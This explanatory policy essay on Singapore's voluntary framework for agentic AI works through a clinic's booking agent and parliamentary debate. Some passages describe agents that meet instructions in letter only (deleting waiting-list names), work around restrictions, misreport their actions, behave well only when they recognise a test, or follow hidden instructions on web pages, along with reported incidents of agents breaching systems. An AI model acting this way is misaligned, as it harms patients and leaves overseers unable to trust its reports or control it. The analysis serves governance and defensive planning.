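The excuse is weaker for misuse inside an honest organisation. A doctor who is about to leave might ask the agent to export the patient list for a new practice. The clinic would want to prevent this, and least privilege and IMDA's rules on delegation would help. But none of IMDA's risk factors concerns the motives of the people using the agent. Threat modelling could cover them if the manager thinks of her colleagues as possible attackers. She could add a question to her assessment about the worst thing a member of staff could deliberately do with the agent.

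### When the agent works against its instructions

IMDA lists sources of risk such as hallucinated plans and badly deployed protocols, but it does not include agents that understand an instruction and still act against it, or agents that give a false account of what they did.

A related problem, which GovTech's *For AI Developers* lists among the baseline risks of any agent, is that a poorly aligned model may pursue objectives that technically satisfy its instructions. For example, if the clinic told its agent to keep the waiting list below 20 names, the agent might delete names.

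Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe rogue agents in terms of "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Auth0's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications Lessons*, a summary by a company that sells login software, defines them as "compromised agents", which suggests that an attacker is involved. The clinic would need to know which kind it had, because removing an intruder and changing the passwords could fix a compromised agent but not a misaligned one.

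It is hard to establish whether a model acts "knowingly", but the clinic can instead check whether the agent mentioned a rule in its written reasoning before breaking it, or whether its report contradicts the log. In several of the 2026 incidents, the agent mentioned the rule first. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking and disclosing misalignment, including new ways for models to act without authorisation, coordinate with one another or evade oversight. It also disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Those reports are enough to justify listing the problem as a risk, but they don't show that a booking agent is likely to have it.

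### Can a deployer choose safeguards without knowing the cause?

One could reply that IMDA's list of outcomes already covers such an agent through its effects. An action outside the agent's authority is unauthorised whatever caused it, and a patient who loses an appointment is harmed whatever the agent's goal was. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the Replit database deletion as their example of a rogue agent, and IMDA's list would cover it as an unauthorised action and a disruption. A list of outcomes also doesn't depend on a theory of why models misbehave, which is useful because such theories can change, as when Anthropic had to revise its explanation of its own models' break-ins within two months.

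The reply works for limits on what an agent can do. An agent with no tool for editing medical records can't alter one by mistake, under an attacker's influence or in pursuit of some other goal, so the manager can remove the tool without first working out which of these might happen.

Other safeguards do depend on the cause. Suppose the agent emails a patient's record to a stranger:

| Why the agent sent the record | What would help | What would help little |
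|---|---|---|
| It misread the receptionist's request | A clearer request, or a question back to her | Keeping strangers' text away from the agent |
| A stranger's email told it to | Keeping strangers' text away from the records | Clearer requests from staff |
| A member of staff wanted the record sent | Limiting the agent to that person's own access rights | A model that resists planted instructions |
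| It was working around a restriction | A block in the software, and a log the agent can't edit | Asking the agent to explain itself |

The cause also affects how well a partial safeguard works. If accidental leaks are spread evenly over the agent's 20 possible paths, closing 15 of them prevents three quarters of those leaks. But an agent that looks for a way round the restriction may use one of the other five.

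Concealment also makes tests and records less useful. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, even 30,000 clean test runs are no evidence of how it will handle real bookings.

A manager can set an agent's permissions by considering only the possible outcomes, but to design tests and monitoring she also needs to consider what might cause them. Khoo and colleagues' method helps because it links each risk to a type of failure and to specific controls. But it groups poor performance, unreliability and misalignment together as agent failure, so although it distinguishes attacks from faults, it doesn't distinguish mistakes from workarounds.

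### The case for voluntary guidance

At the launch, Teo admitted that the framework was not yet as "fully fleshed out" as the government wanted. Guidance can be useful before it is finished, but a law that incomplete would be hard to defend. IMDA calls the framework a "living document" and revised it within four months.

In July, Teo said that the errors and risks of agents were still "honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). If Singapore had passed a law in January, it might have required the wrong safeguards. For example, the experiments on tired and inattentive reviewers suggest that requiring a person to approve every payment might stop few bad payments.

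Existing law still applies to organisations that use agents. In its answer to Yeo, MDDI wrote that the need for regulation depends on how people use a technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures deal with that harm. An employer whose agent screens applicants, for example, will have to comply with the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act. When the government found existing law inadequate against manipulated images of election candidates, it passed a new law. MDDI added that sector guidelines, even if voluntary at first, give regulators useful feedback for future policy. The Ministry of Health has updated its AI guidelines, which the clinic would need to read alongside IMDA's.

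Guidance may also spread knowledge more evenly. Teo told reporters in January that the framework was partly meant to help small and medium-sized companies, according to The Star. A small clinic, for example, can't afford a team to research techniques such as taint tracing.

The framework has supporters in industry. April Chin, co-chief executive of Resaro, said it filled "a critical gap in policy guidance for agentic AI", according to Apolitical's *Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI*. Resaro tests AI systems for other businesses, and AsiaOne lists it among the first five firms that Singapore accredited for this work in October. Chin may well be right, but her company benefits when deployers take such guidance seriously.

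### The case against relying on it

The clinic could ignore every recommendation in the framework, and that alone would not break any law. Its patients bear much of the harm, yet they can't see whether the clinic tests the agent or limits its access. A clinic that pays for safeguards also has higher costs than a competitor that skips them, and the competitor may never discover its own leaks.

Outright opponents of the voluntary approach are harder to find than sceptical questioners, most of whom are MPs. When Sylvia Lim asked in May what would make the framework enforceable, MDDI answered that it would monitor how sectors use agents and adjust the framework as necessary, but did not say what would trigger a change. In August, Cai Yinzhou asked what standard of care applies to organisations deploying agents, and whether high-consequence uses would face mandatory requirements. MDDI (2026) described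 the framework's advice on accountability and referred him to its July answer to Yeo, which lists considerations but gives no threshold.

Cai's question about the standard of care matters because voluntary guidance can carry legal weight. If a patient sued over a leaked record, a court might use the framework to decide what a careful clinic would have done. The clinic can't predict how much weight the court would give the framework.

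The framework also creates no duty to report incidents. Data protection law requires the clinic to report some data leaks. But if the agent cancels another patient's appointment without permission and exposes no data, that law doesn't require the clinic to report it, and other clinics using the same agent won't hear about the problem.

In October, the MP Alex Yam asked whether AI developers must promptly notify the authorities of incidents. OpenAI had discovered in August that its agent had breached an Australian government system, but told the Australian authorities only weeks later. Tan Kiat How replied that Singapore "certainly welcomes" companies that take responsibility. He put the onus on Singapore and its organisations to protect themselves, and said the government would keep reviewing its reporting rules, according to AsiaOne's *'Cannot wait for others to tell us'* (2026).

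On 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told a virtual meeting of leaders that serious failures and near misses may not trigger existing reporting requirements, even though others could learn from them. He proposed an international pilot modelled on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes. Interested countries would first agree on incident categories and what information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely.

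If nobody fully understands the risks of agents, as Teo says, that is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but it is also an argument for compulsory reporting, because a regulator can ask what went wrong without knowing which safeguard would have prevented it. But if every misread date counted as an incident, clinics would send in reports that nobody had time to read. A company that must report whatever it finds may also look less carefully. Wong's pilot could help define a sensible reporting threshold, but it would cover only the countries that choose to join.

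### Is anyone following the framework?

Apolitical reports that Amazon Web Services, Google, DBS and Salesforce were among the companies that gave IMDA feedback or supplied case studies. Their participation is some evidence of interest.

Organisations that gave feedback don't necessarily follow the advice, though, and the case studies are a poor guide to ordinary practice. Companies with good work to describe are the most likely to volunteer. The contributors are mostly technology companies, large corporations and government bodies, and none resembles a small clinic that bought an agent. Some of the work, including GovTech's rollout of coding agents and the government's trial with Google, began before the framework existed, so the framework can't have caused the good practice IMDA recorded there. There seems to be no public count of how many organisations follow the framework, or any comparison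 of their incidents with those of organisations that don't.

Uptake can also be uneven within an organisation. Tan Kiat How cited an employee at the food company Bee Cheng Hiang who used an AI-generated script to send emails and exposed more than 95,000 customers' addresses. The tool was a script rather than an agent, but staff can bring in agents just as easily. A compulsory framework would not solve this by itself, because an organisation can't assess a tool it doesn't know about.

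### The government's position in October and November 2026

On 6 October, Teo told Parliament that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses of AI. She also said that no government agency had received a report of a cyberattack on its systems by an unsupervised agent. This is only mildly reassuring because such attacks can go unnoticed, as they did at the first organisations that Anthropic's models broke into.

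The next day, Tan Kiat How said that existing guidelines and regulations apply to agents and that the government was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen" them. A year earlier, in October 2025, the MP Andre Low had asked for the government's specific plan to regulate agents, and MDDI (2025) gave almost the same answer, that it was "reviewing how to adapt and strengthen these frameworks and systems". Between the two answers, the government published the framework, revised it and prepared a testing kit, but the review has not yet produced binding rules for agents in general.

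Some sectors may get firmer requirements sooner. According to *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review* (Tan, 2026), regulators already work with operators of critical services, such as power or water, to decide which safeguards they need, "whether voluntary or not". MAS plans to consult the financial sector in 2027 on whether it needs further guidance about agents.

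Singapore has asked for stricter rules internationally. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan raised the idea of such a treaty at the United Nations in September. The same week, Singapore joined more than 20 countries and the European Union in calling for binding international oversight of the most advanced AI models. That oversight would apply to the models rather than to the clinics and banks that use them, so it doesn't contradict the voluntary framework. But Balakrishnan also told the UN that "rules do not stop us or slow us down", which is hard to reconcile with the view that binding rules would hold back useful agents.

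In Parliament on 4 November, the MP Tin Pei Ling proposed a registry that different parties could use to verify an agent's identity and what it was authorised to do. For instance, if a patient's personal agent wrote to a clinic, the clinic could check whose agent it was and whether it was allowed to request test results as well as book appointments.

Jasmin Lau supported the aim but did not commit the government to a national registry, which she said might eventually be needed. According to AsiaOne, IMDA is exploring with Google, Cloudflare and two other companies whether the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, could also identify agents. GovTech is building an internal registry of the government's AI agents and the officers responsible for them. Lau said that trust depends on knowing an agent's identity, what it is allowed to do and who is accountable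 for it. A registry could help with all three, but it wouldn't prevent a registered agent from making mistakes such as booking the wrong date.

### Advice for people with their own agents

IMDA wrote the framework for organisations, so it reaches consumers only through what companies tell their customers. The gym user in Australia and the keyboard seller in Toronto were both private individuals with personal agents. On 6 November, IMDA, CSA and GovTech issued an advisory for people like them. AsiaOne's *Thinking of using a personal AI agent?* (2026) describes its five steps:

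1. Limit access. Users should connect only the accounts the agent needs, keep it away from banking, government and healthcare accounts, and never give it passwords or one-time codes.
2. Control important actions. They should start with read-only access and approve significant actions one at a time, instead of choosing "always allow".
3. Find out what happens to the data, including how long the provider keeps it and whether it uses the data to train models.
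4. Watch for scams. Websites and messages may contain hidden instructions, so users should monitor an agent while it browses.
5. Consider other people. Users should delete unnecessary details about friends and family, label messages that an agent has written, and not tell an agent to get round a paywall or login.

The last step covers some of what the framework's five outcomes miss, because it deals with users who deliberately misuse an agent. The advice on one-time approval might also have helped the seller in Toronto, who had given his agent standing permission to send messages. It would have helped the gym user less, since he only asked whether he could move up the waiting list. Following the advisory also takes a lot of attention. A person who watches an agent browse saves little time, and paid testers who reviewed an agent's commands one by one still missed most of the dangerous ones.

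The advisory warns that users may be liable for what their agents do, but the warning doesn't create that liability or explain how a court would divide the blame between a user and the company that made the agent. Suppose a patient asks her agent for "the earliest appointment you can get", and it reserves twelve slots at a clinic. The clinic turns other patients away and loses a morning's income. The patient never asked for twelve slots, the agent's maker may point to the permissions she gave it, and the clinic's software accepted every booking.
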